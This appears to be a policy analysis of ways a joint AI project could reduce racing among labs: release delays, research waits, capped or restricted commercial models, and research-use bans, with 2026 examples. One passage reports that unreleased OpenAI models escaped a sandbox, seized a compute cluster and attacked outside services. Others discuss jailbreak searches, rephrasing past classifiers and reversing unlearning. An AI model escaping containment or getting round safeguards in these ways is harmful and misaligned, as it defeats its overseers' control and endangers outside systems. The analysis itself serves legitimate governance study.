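Regular release dates might not reduce the average reward for speed. If the dates are about 180 days apart, a lab that doesn't know when it will finish has roughly a 1 in 180 chance that saving one day will let it catch an earlier date, which would bring its release forward by about 180 days. On average, saving a day of work still brings the release forward by a day, as it would with no rule.

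The project could instead wait until every contractor was ready, but the slowest contractor could delay the rest. Having all the contractors sell the same project model would be simpler, because there would be only one finishing date. The project would also have to fix which version they could sell. Otherwise a lab that finished in February would spend the next five months improving its model, and the labs would compete over quality on July 1 instead of over who finished first.

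Contractors would also need to receive the model at the same time. In discussing open source, Gan points out that a lab that delays publishing its findings keeps a head start until it publishes them. A contractor that had worked with the project's model for months before the others saw it would have a similar advantage, even if they all began selling on the same day.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

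A research wait is the only one of these rules that directly slows development. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, whose *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that labs should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes a law barring any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities from helping to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

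Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research meant to make future models more capable. Its safety researchers can use the model at once. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the choice of 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, partly to pressure from investors.

A research wait applies to each new model, so the delays accumulate over several generations. But research doesn't stop during the wait. It continues with the previous model, which is usually only a little worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the overall effect. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

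| Length of each wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland's figures are also medians of wide distributions, and those for the longer wait are based on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

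Amodei hoped in his September essay that slowing down might gain an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that the waits proposed so far would gain far less. In Gan's model, if all labs halve their research share, they finish about four months later and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 66 percent. With a full year's delay, the best common rule lowers it to 47 percent. The model's delays come from labs doing less research rather than using older models, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effect of delaying commercial release.

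As with sales, the effect depends on who has to wait. If Anthropic alone kept to a 14-day wait and reached the end of the takeoff period four weeks later, its odds against each rival would fall by about 7 percent. A wait that bound every lab would slow them all without changing the odds. But the labs wouldn't want to go slower, and they would look for other ways to speed up, such as giving more chips to research with the older model. Lifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a wait with a cap on the share of compute that goes to capability research. The cap would slow labs immediately, and the wait would have a larger effect in the long run.

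A delay on using a new model for internal research is much harder to enforce than a delay on sales, because outsiders can see a product launch but not which model wrote a lab's code. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the lab send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For a set period afterwards, initially 10 days and possibly rising to 90, the lab could use that version only for safety testing. Training could continue during the wait, partly because blocking it would encourage labs to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could let the lab use one version early to deal with a particular incident.

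The hash would also help enforce sales delays. Without it, a lab could declare a rough early version "finished" to start the delay, then sell a much better version when the delay ended.

A delay on using new models for AI research would leave a loophole if it covered only a lab's use of its own models. The lab could sell access to a new model on the first day, and a rival could use it to speed up its own research. To close the loophole, a joint project would have to extend the delay to customers who build frontier models.

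### What happens between finishing and selling

During a delay on sales, a lab has models that the public can't yet buy, and the best use of that time is to find dangers and prepare for them. Bau's *darios weird race to the top* (2026) describes how Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model in April because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic gave it first to technology and cybersecurity firms, through Project Glasswing, so they could fix their systems before similar abilities spread.

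Anthropic later delayed an earlier stage of development, postponing the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. The Straits Times reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. So a delay can be useful for safety even if it barely slows capabilities.

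A model can do harm before anyone sells it. In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox (a closed test environment), took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, according to an August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress. A ban on sales would not have prevented this.

The people inside the lab would also have the better model to themselves during the delay. If a contractor finished a new model every four months and had to wait six months to sell each one, its researchers would always be using a model one or two generations ahead of anything on the market. IFP warns that a widening gap could concentrate economic power in one company, or give it an advantage in hacking or persuasion. A long delay on sales with no delay on research would be worst for racing, because the contractor's lead over its customers would grow without slowing the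 arrival of its next model.

Delaying commercial release would make it harder for outsiders to judge how fast AI was advancing. Competitors might overestimate each other's hidden progress and hurry, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that restraint is harder when firms can't see what their rivals have.

### The White House as gatekeeper

The United States began to delay releases in 2026, without a joint project and mostly without a law. In June, President Trump signed an executive order establishing government vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order called participation voluntary. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline that month, days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive barring foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks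 later, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the administration.

In July the White House launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to find and fix software vulnerabilities. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, a person familiar with the plan said it would let the White House decide which companies could use new models. An official denied that the government approves releases and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar program, now need government approval.

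Some of this process is confidential. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described secret safety measures that the White House was working on with AI companies. It also reported that lawmakers had attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Secrecy may be necessary when the subject is an unpatched vulnerability, but it also makes it hard for a delayed lab to tell whether its rivals face the same rules.

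Under Gan's formula, a three-week delay that affects only one lab lowers its odds against each rival by about 5 percent. That loss is modest, but a lab can avoid it through better relations with officials, so case-by-case delays give labs a reason to compete for political favour as well as for customers. A joint project could remove most of that incentive by publishing the length of the delay in advance and applying it to every lab.

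Allies have already lost access to new models. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that in September the White House asked the companies to keep new models from British government testers until US systems were secure. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the explanation "Because they're American companies". Britain would be a founding member of MacAskill's project, and if its testers had to wait for Washington, it would be paying for models it couldn't examine. A treaty with a delay rule would therefore need to give every member's testers access from the first day.

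### Who objects to delay?

Companies object more to the government's discretion than to the wait. OpenAI accepted the limits on Sol as a temporary step but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. Amodei would let the government block sales and internal use of a dangerous model, provided it followed a defined procedure that prevented arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but still prefers them to leaving the decision with the companies. Amodei's proposals have had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

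Customers who aren't on the list object that competitors with early access can use it to improve their products or cut their costs. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that companies are eager to join the "trusted partner" program, but that people outside the administration understand little about how it works. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" without any law or oversight. Delaying release for all customers would be fairer, but defenders would lose the chance to prepare.

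People who want AI to spread widely argue that delaying commercial release restrains the wrong activity. IFP would want any slowdown to target the riskiest automated research and move the freed chips and staff to serving customers, building applications or making AI safer. On this view, a fixed wait on sales is misdirected because it withholds a finished model from hospitals and small businesses while the lab continues the research that worries people. Delaying research fits this view much better, since customers could have the model as soon as it passed its safety tests.

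Others think some delays don't reduce danger at all. The security expert Alex Stamos reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon and told reporters in June that he had found no risks that weren't also present in other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. When the Chinese lab Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that other countries wouldn't follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down".

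This objection is stronger for longer delays. Raschka's latest estimate put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best model on sale. If American labs held each new model back for six months and the followers kept up their pace, anyone could download an equally good model about three months before the American one went on sale. The followers might not keep up, because they would have no new American model to distill. If they did keep up, a delay of more than about three months would mostly affect whose model people used.

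Critics who want more delay are just as dissatisfied. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) optimistically assumes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous capabilities. Even if all research stopped for 14 days at each generation, that would add only 84 days. Lifland wants a longer pause in research and, above all, an agreement with China, because years of slowdown would use up any lead the United States has.

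## Could commercial versions be made weaker or barred from some uses?

A joint project could let contractors sell a model immediately, rather than after a delay, but limit the commercial version. It could cap the model's capabilities, which might mean that it can't write working cyberattacks for anyone. Or it could set a field-of-use restriction, a licence term that allows some purposes and forbids others. Such a term might let a bank use the model to test its own systems by attacking them, but not to attack anyone else's.

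Most limits on commercial versions exist to prevent misuse, and a limit can do that well without slowing a race at all. A lab whose product won't help with bioweapons can still win the market. To affect racing, a limit has to cover abilities that many customers pay for or that labs use to build their next model.

### Four ways to weaken a model

| Method | What the lab does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
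| Smaller model | Sells a cheaper model, often distilled from the full one | Useful abilities fall along with dangerous ones |
| Filtered training data | Leaves a subject out of the training material | The model may pick up the ability from related subjects |
| Removal after training | Trains the finished model to lose an ability | Further training often brings the ability back |
| Access safeguards | Leaves the model alone and blocks certain requests | Anyone with the weights has the full model |

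Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for this open-weight model so that the release wouldn't extend what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained on the unfiltered data.

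The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model still solved 81 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for the previous model, Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training, across hundreds of kinds of task. The extra training raised the hacking score by 57 points, and the filter lowered it by less than 10. The score probably rose because a model that gets much better at programming also gets better at breaking programs, even if nobody teaches it to.

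Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on skills. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch without text on dangerous biology. This didn't harm the models' other abilities, and they still lacked the dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. But they could use dangerous information included in the prompt. They had only 6.9 billion parameters, compared with nearly 3 trillion for Kimi, so the result may not carry over to frontier models.

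Removing an ability after training has worked less well. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts and asked about the others. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy, which suggests that the unlearning had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them. Bruce Lee and colleagues (2025) got better results by suppressing an ability and then distilling the model into a partly scrambled copy of itself. The ability then came back about as slowly as in a model retrained on filtered data, and the method took 60 to 80 percent as much computing as that retraining.

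All these tests measure how hard it is for an attacker with modest resources to undo the change. A rival lab has far more compute than such an attacker and can train a missing ability back in as part of its ordinary work. If a joint project gave licensees weakened weights, as Belfield's second option might require, this could stop hackers from undoing the change for a while, but it would do little to stop another developer from building on the model.

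### How Mythos differs from Fable

Anthropic limits access to its models without weakening the models themselves. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos have identical weights. Anyone can buy Fable, but separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests in certain risky fields. Mythos has more permissive safeguards and is available only to users Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions.

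When a classifier detects a forbidden request in one of Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker Claude Opus model answers it, and the app tells the user. Companies that reach Fable through the API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. When Anthropic launched version 5 in June, it planned a biology program that would lift the biology safeguards for vetted users but keep the cybersecurity ones, so access to Mythos already works partly as a field-of-use restriction.

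This cap is much tighter than Moonshot's. Anthropic found in its tests that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, as long as nobody tried to evade them. Outsiders then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards generally, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

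The restrictions mainly burden legitimate users in the affected fields. At first, most biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 were redirected to the weaker model. In a later update on its biology safeguards, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Other customers hardly notice the cap, because more than 95 percent of sessions at launch involved no fallback. Most of the commercial reward therefore remains, so labs still have a reason to race for it.

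An access cap also depends on who has the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5 acknowledges that a well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. A contractor that held the project's weights wouldn't need to steal them, and its own researchers could keep using the full version while it sold a capped one.

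### What happened to earlier caps

The US government has capped the performance of commercial technology several times. From 1990 it deliberately added error to the civilian signal from its GPS satellites, so a civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres while military receivers stayed accurate. Engineers soon got around this by using a receiver at a known location to measure the error and broadcast a correction to others nearby. The US Coast Guard itself set up such a service for ships.

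President Clinton ended the degradation in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved roughly tenfold overnight. By then the military had shown that it could deny the signal in a particular region instead, and Europe was planning its own satellites. The government ran the service, so it could stop degrading the signal whenever it wanted. It had already done so during the Gulf War, when American troops were short of military receivers and used civilian ones.

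Caps are harder to withdraw when they are built into products that people keep. In the 1990s, American export rules generally limited encryption software sold abroad to secret keys of 40 bits, or about a trillion possibilities. In 1995, a French researcher broke one of these keys in eight days using ordinary workstations and a couple of larger machines. Foreign companies meanwhile sold the stronger encryption that American companies couldn't export, and a 1999 survey from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

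The government relaxed most of the rules in 2000, but many programs kept the weak settings so that they could still communicate with old software. In 2015, researchers showed that an eavesdropper could trick a modern browser and server into using those settings. One such attack, Logjam, worked against 8.4 percent of the million most popular web domains. A joint project that released the weights of weakened models could leave a similar problem behind, particularly if the models had been made worse at finding security flaws and companies kept using them to check software.

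The US Commerce Department's 2020 rules for satellite images are the closest precedent for a cap tied to what competitors sell. An American company faces few restrictions if foreign sellers already offer similar images. If nobody else offers them, the government can impose temporary conditions, usually for one year and at most for three.

A separate law from 1996 bars American companies from selling images of Israel more detailed than those available from foreign sellers. Regulators set the limit at two metres of ground per pixel. A French satellite launched in 2011 offered images at about half a metre, but regulators kept the two-metre limit until 2020, when they changed it to 40 centimetres. So even a cap that was meant to match foreign sellers fell more than eight years behind them. If an AI regulator fell even one year behind, its own companies would be selling models weaker than ones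 anyone could download for free.

### Can a cap that follows rivals restrain a race?

If the project set a fixed ceiling on the general ability of commercial models, a lab would gain no customers by finishing a better model early once every contractor's product had reached that ceiling. In Gan's terms, the commercial contest between those labs would nearly disappear. They would still compete on price and service, but that speeds up frontier research less.

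Outside labs would keep improving their models past the ceiling set for contractors. Raschka puts the best open-weight model about three months behind the best proprietary one. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, The Decoder reports. On either estimate, if the ceiling were fixed at today's frontier, contractors would probably be selling something worse than a free model within a year.

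The obvious fix is to raise the ceiling whenever an outsider reaches it. Moonshot's choice looks similar. DeepSeek's open model had scored 85.7 percent on the hacking test. Moonshot's unfiltered model would have set a new high for open models, while the filtered one scored just below DeepSeek's. But the filtering took nothing away from hackers, because DeepSeek's model was already available.

Limiting contractors to selling models no better than the best outside model could give them some room to slow down, though this ceiling would rise as outside models improved. Suppose one contractor is five months ahead of the best outside model and another is three months ahead. The first contractor's two-month lead over the second would give it no commercial advantage, because both could sell only what the outsider already offers. The first could fall up to five months behind schedule without losing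 customers, and the second up to three. A third contractor, one month behind the outsider, would have no room to slow down, and the ceiling wouldn't restrict it because its model is already below the limit.

So the time available for slowing down equals the lead over whoever sets the ceiling. That lead could be several months if every leading American lab were under the cap and only foreign open-weight models counted as rivals. If one American lab stayed outside, the ceiling would rise with that lab's products, and the contractors would have to keep up with that lab as they do now. The same would happen if a contractor's privately trained models counted as rivals, because each contractor could then raise its own ceiling.

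Capping the capability of commercial models might also make the ceiling rise more slowly, because followers could distill only capped models. Their own research would still raise it, but perhaps less quickly than they have improved so far.

Limiting the commercial versions doesn't limit what a contractor builds. In the AI 2040 plan, the ceiling applies to both training and products, so a lab can't get far ahead in private. With a cap only on sales, as with a delay only on sales, a contractor could keep using its unreleased models to build new ones, and be ready to sell them when the cap rose or collapsed. Whether it may use the full model for that research is a matter for rules on use rather than sales.

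### From cinema amplifiers to terms of service

Patent owners have long used field-of-use restrictions. The leading American case is *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric*, a 1938 Supreme Court decision. AT&T owned patents on amplifiers and kept the commercial market, including cinemas, for its own group. It allowed the American Transformer Company to make and sell amplifiers only for uses such as home radio. The company sold some to General Talking Pictures for cinemas, and both companies knew the licence didn't allow it. The Court held that the buyer had infringed the patents.

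AT&T could therefore enforce the limit against a company that had never signed a contract with it. The Court clarified where this power ends in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* in 2017. Once a patent owner sells a product, or a licensee sells one within the terms of its licence, patent law gives the patent owner no further control over how the buyer uses it. The patent owner can still get the buyer to agree to restrictions, but can enforce them only under contract law.

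AI companies rely mostly on such promises. A lab may be able to patent a training method, but it would have to publish the method and might be unable to enforce the patent against competitors abroad. It is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights, since no person wrote them. Most customers get only API access anyway, and agree to the seller's terms. Anthropic's terms, for example, already forbid using Claude to develop competing models.

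A contract generally binds only the people who agree to it. If a customer uses a project-derived model to design a better training method and passes it to a friend at another lab, the project may have a claim against the customer but probably not against the other lab. Even if the project won damages years later, the other lab would still have the method. Trade-secret law could help if someone leaked the weights or the project's own methods, but it's less clear that it would help with ideas a model produced for a paying customer.

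Unlike private labs, the members of a joint project can legislate. They could make it illegal to use the project's models for forbidden purposes, even for users who had signed nothing. The project could also write the restrictions into each contractor's commercial licence, along with a right to inspect the contractor's records, and revoke the licence after a serious breach. For a lab earning billions from the models, losing the licence would be a much bigger threat than a lawsuit.

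### Why research use matters

The restriction most relevant to racing would forbid using project-derived models for frontier AI research outside the project. Its value depends on how much such models help with that research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of this, the ability to choose experiments and draw the right conclusions from them.

Sherburn gave 20 AI models eight open-ended problems typical of frontier AI research. Each model decided which experiments to run, and the same coding agent always carried them out, so a model couldn't do well just by writing better code. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 AI chip or 120 hours of real time. Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem.

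The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as those experts, meaning it could reach the same score with less than half the experimental compute. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but entirely above 1. An average run by the model also cost about a thirtieth as much as one by an expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores have improved much more steadily, so the recent jump is mostly in how efficiently they reach a good result.

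Gan's equations show roughly how much this could help a lab in a race. If one of three labs got 2.3 times as much from its research compute as the other two, it would finish in a little under 14 months instead of 18, and its chance of winning the commercial prize would rise from 33 to 41 percent. Rivals would have AI researchers of their own, so the real advantage would depend on the difference between the models. But if efficiency keeps doubling every three months, a model only four months newer would be about 2.5 times as efficient, a gap as large as the one in the example.

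TasteVal covers only experiments on a problem someone else has chosen, so it can't measure how much faster a whole lab works. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI speeds up research and development inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. This suggests that the research advantage is real.

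If contractors sold an unrestricted model derived from the project, labs without contracts would get the advantage too. The leaders' lead would shrink, but everyone would develop AI faster, including labs that hadn't agreed to any of the project's safety rules.

### What would a research ban cover?

Anthropic tried a version of this ban in June 2026. Fable 5's classifiers look for work on frontier language models, which the system card says includes building pre-training software, connecting many chips for a training run, and designing AI chips. The company said it was worried about speeding up other developers that might lack comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious that risk was. It expected the vast majority of AI research to be unaffected.

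The first version gave users deliberately worse help without telling them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes an immediate outcry from critics who worried that the secret limits would interfere with academic research. A scientist who doesn't know that a model's answers have been weakened may trust a bad result. Within two days Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. Flagged requests now go to an Opus model, as they do in other restricted fields. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop these refusals altogether.

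Visible limits also have a drawback, because a rival can rephrase a blocked request until it gets through. That drawback is acceptable because visible limits let honest users know what they are getting.

Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that some critics suspected Anthropic simply didn't want its models to help competitors. Anthropic could have had this motive as well as its stated one, and outsiders can't tell from the rule itself. The rule restricts Anthropic's customers but leaves Anthropic free to use the model for its own frontier research. If a joint project copied that arrangement, its contractors would gain a research advantage over everyone else, and labs would also race to become contractors.

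A ban meant to reduce racing would therefore have to cover contractors first. It would need to include distillation, and also choosing and interpreting experiments. Those last two tasks are not among Anthropic's three examples, but TasteVal suggests models already do them well. Safety research should probably be exempt, but methods for understanding or controlling a model can also make it more capable, so someone would have to judge the difficult cases.

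### Telling research from ordinary coding

Much of the work on AI training software looks like any other programming. An engineer might ask a model to speed up a matrix calculation on a particular chip, and the result could be used in a video game, a weather forecast or a frontier training run. A lab that wanted to hide its purpose could split a project into hundreds of such requests and send them from separate accounts.

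Even a good classifier would make a lot of mistakes, because frontier research is a tiny part of all coding. If 1,000 out of a million coding requests serve frontier research, a classifier that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag 900 forbidden requests and 9,990 innocent ones. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises with any rare activity. Switching flagged requests to a weaker model would annoy programmers less than refusing to answer, but they are among the labs' most important customers and might well move to a competitor.

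Restricting certain customers may work better than screening each request. Few organisations have enough chips for a training run above the draft treaty's threshold of 10^27 FLOP. The project could forbid those organisations to use its models for research and inspect how they used them, without restricting hospitals, game studios and most universities. A barred lab could still buy access under false names, as the distillation campaigns show. But to use a model as a full-time researcher, the lab would have to send it a lot of private code and experimental data, which would be conspicuous and risky.

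Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable and Mythos for 30 days to find attacks spread over many requests. A joint project could keep similar records of its contractors' use for longer, and compare them with each lab's private training runs. If a contractor's engineers spent weeks asking the project's model about training methods, and the contractor's private model improved just afterward, an inspector would have good reason to look more closely.

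It would be hard to stop contractors from using the project's model to help build their private frontier models, because they have legitimate reasons to code with it all day, both for the project and for their products. An engineer may work on a product in the morning and on a private frontier model in the afternoon. The cleanest rule would let a contractor use the model only inside the project's data centres and require it to keep its private frontier code out of them. Contractors would certainly object, because this would slow their product work. Engineers could also still remember ideas they got while using the model and apply them to private frontier work.

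If a contractor had no private frontier program, most of these difficulties would disappear, because there would be no forbidden work for the model to help with. A research ban is most useful alongside a ban on outside frontier training, as a second check on labs that might be cheating. Without the training ban, inspectors would have to police thousands of small decisions inside companies that would benefit from breaking the research ban.

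### When a government is the customer

Labs also have to maintain use limits when customers reject them. Anthropic faced this problem with its Pentagon contract in early 2026. The company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. Neither gave way, and on February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors.

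OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. The Pentagon could reject one lab's terms because it had other labs to choose from, and each of those could gain by being more flexible. Commercial rivalry can weaken limits on use in this way even if it does not affect the speed of research. If every contractor sold the same model on the same terms, no customer could get a looser licence by switching contractors.

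The courts have given Anthropic only partial protection. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

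That reasoning conflicts with access safeguards, which work because the seller can control what the model does after the sale. A government that distrusts a contractor's control might demand a copy that the contractor can't control. The project could avoid part of this conflict by running the safeguards itself, so that no private company could change or withdraw the model.

But the governments that owned the project would also be its most powerful customers. Limits on their own use would be fairly secure if any exemption needed the two-thirds vote that MacAskill's draft requires for major decisions, and even more secure if no government could decrypt the weights alone. If each government could set its own terms, the ban on using the models for AI research would be especially vulnerable. A government afraid of losing to China would want its national laboratories to use the best model for that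 research, and would probably hire the contractor labs to help.

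## Could the public get the products without one developer winning the market?

Sales can benefit the public as well as the labs. Companies look for customers that a treaty organisation might never think of, such as dentists, farm suppliers or schools that teach in Welsh. If several companies sell similar models, they compete on price, and it is harder for one project to decide alone who gets to use advanced AI. A project that refused all sales would give up these advantages, so its members would need to know which of these benefits depend on the developer also being the seller.

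Prices have fallen. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

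The estimate doesn't isolate the effect of competition. The cost of a given score falls fastest when a model has just reached it, by 66 percent in a quarter, and only half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this may be because companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. A monopolist would have had the better technology too, though it might have kept more of the savings. Nils Lehr, a commenter on the article, added that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall may come from this subsidy.

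Other measures show much smaller price falls. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses posted prices for 3,208 models and finds that the price of a given quality fell by about half each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models use more tokens for the same work. So customers have gained from the present market, but probably by less than 13-fold a year, and nobody knows how much of the gain came from rivalry between sellers.

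As long as the companies selling the models also develop them, that rivalry gives them a reason to develop faster as well as to cut prices. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A company that stopped improving its models would soon be charging for something people could run at home.

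### Can one organisation develop the models and others sell them?

In a design that Hadshar and Davidson mention, one project does the pre-training and safety testing and private companies sell the models, so there would be many sellers but only one developer. In Davidson's more detailed description, the "Pre-Training Project" could do further training only where pre-training or safety testing required it. More than five companies would sell the models, build software around them, and check that each product was safe for its particular use. The project could do none of the companies' work itself, and outsiders would monitor it closely.

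The companies couldn't race each other to the frontier through bigger training runs, because only the project could increase the "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) used in pre-training. The project would have no products of its own to favour and no huge profits to spend on lobbying. Davidson calls the idea potentially promising, says it needs more work, and acknowledges that countries could keep racing each other.

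A joint project could hire one lab to do the pre-training and license others to sell the resulting models. But the lab that did the pre-training would have to give up its own products, which for a company like Anthropic means nearly all its revenue. The project could instead borrow researchers from several labs, but they would take what they learned back to companies that sell models.

The sellers might still lobby for faster releases, though each would have less reason to do it alone. If they all received each new model on the same day, a release would help a seller's competitors as much as the seller itself, and competition would pass much of the benefit on to customers. But the sellers would all want to stay ahead of free open-weight models. If the project paused for longer than its lead over the best of these, they would all start losing customers, so they would probably lobby hardest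 during a long pause, when the project most needed to resist. MacAskill's two-thirds rule for deployment decisions would help, because the sellers would have to persuade several governments.

A more serious weakness is that companies can advance the frontier by adapting an existing model. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as its earlier V3, mostly by training it through trial and error on problems with checkable answers. R1 scored 80 percent on the AIME mathematics test, compared with 39 percent for V3. DeepSeek estimated that this step cost about $294,000 in computing, compared with nearly $6 million for the base model. Under a rule that restricted only pre-training, Davidson's companies could compete to make the next improvement of this kind, and the first to find one would win customers from the rest.

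The project could require the companies to do their fine-tuning on its own computers, where it could cap the compute and monitor the work. It could also keep a list of permitted methods, since it is already responsible for testing whether such methods are safe. A company that found a new general method would have to submit it for approval, and everyone could use it once approved. That would remove most of the reward for finding one, but companies could still compete on narrower work.

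### Who would keep the project to its remit?

Davidson's exception for further training is large because it lets the project turn its models into agents that do AI research. The project would therefore have the best AI researchers in the world and no domestic competitor. The sellers would quickly notice if the project launched a product, since they would lose customers, but they would have much more trouble noticing that it had kept a better model for itself. To detect that, monitors would need access to the project's computers and enough expertise to understand what was running on them.

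The project's owners might also expand what it is allowed to do. A government worried about a foreign rival could ask for a military version, and the project would be the obvious place to build one. A treaty could require a supermajority for any new activity, but the members might all want the same military version.

Davidson expects the project couldn't charge monopoly prices, because it would sell nothing to the public. But as the model's only supplier, it could charge the sellers so much that their customers paid nearly monopoly prices. The treaty would have to limit the fee, perhaps to the cost of training and running the model plus a modest return. Members that had invested hundreds of billions of dollars would be tempted to push for a higher fee.

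Gertz and Kilcrease warn that governments may lose power over an AI company that becomes too big to fail, and that a market with many companies makes it harder to control access and agree on safety practices. Davidson's design could have both problems. If every seller depended on one base model, shutting it down after a bad test result would interrupt thousands of businesses, so the project would need to keep an older model ready to replace it.

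### What would finishing first be worth?

Davidson's plan relies on equal access, which is one of several ways to shrink the commercial prize and keep the products on sale.

| Arrangement | Reward for finishing first | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Every licensee gets the same model on the same day | Small, mostly a head start in product design | Sellers compete, so prices depend largely on the licence fee |
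| Developers sell their own models and pool profits | Shrinks as they pool more | Less reason to undercut each other |
| The project sells and states share the revenue | None from customers | The project sets the price |

Equal access does the least damage to competition between sellers. The project could offset the builder's head start by giving every licensee the same few months to prepare, with full documentation, or by keeping the builder out of the market for that time. It would also have to license any company that met its security standards, because with only two or three licensees the public would get little of the price competition that justified the arrangement.

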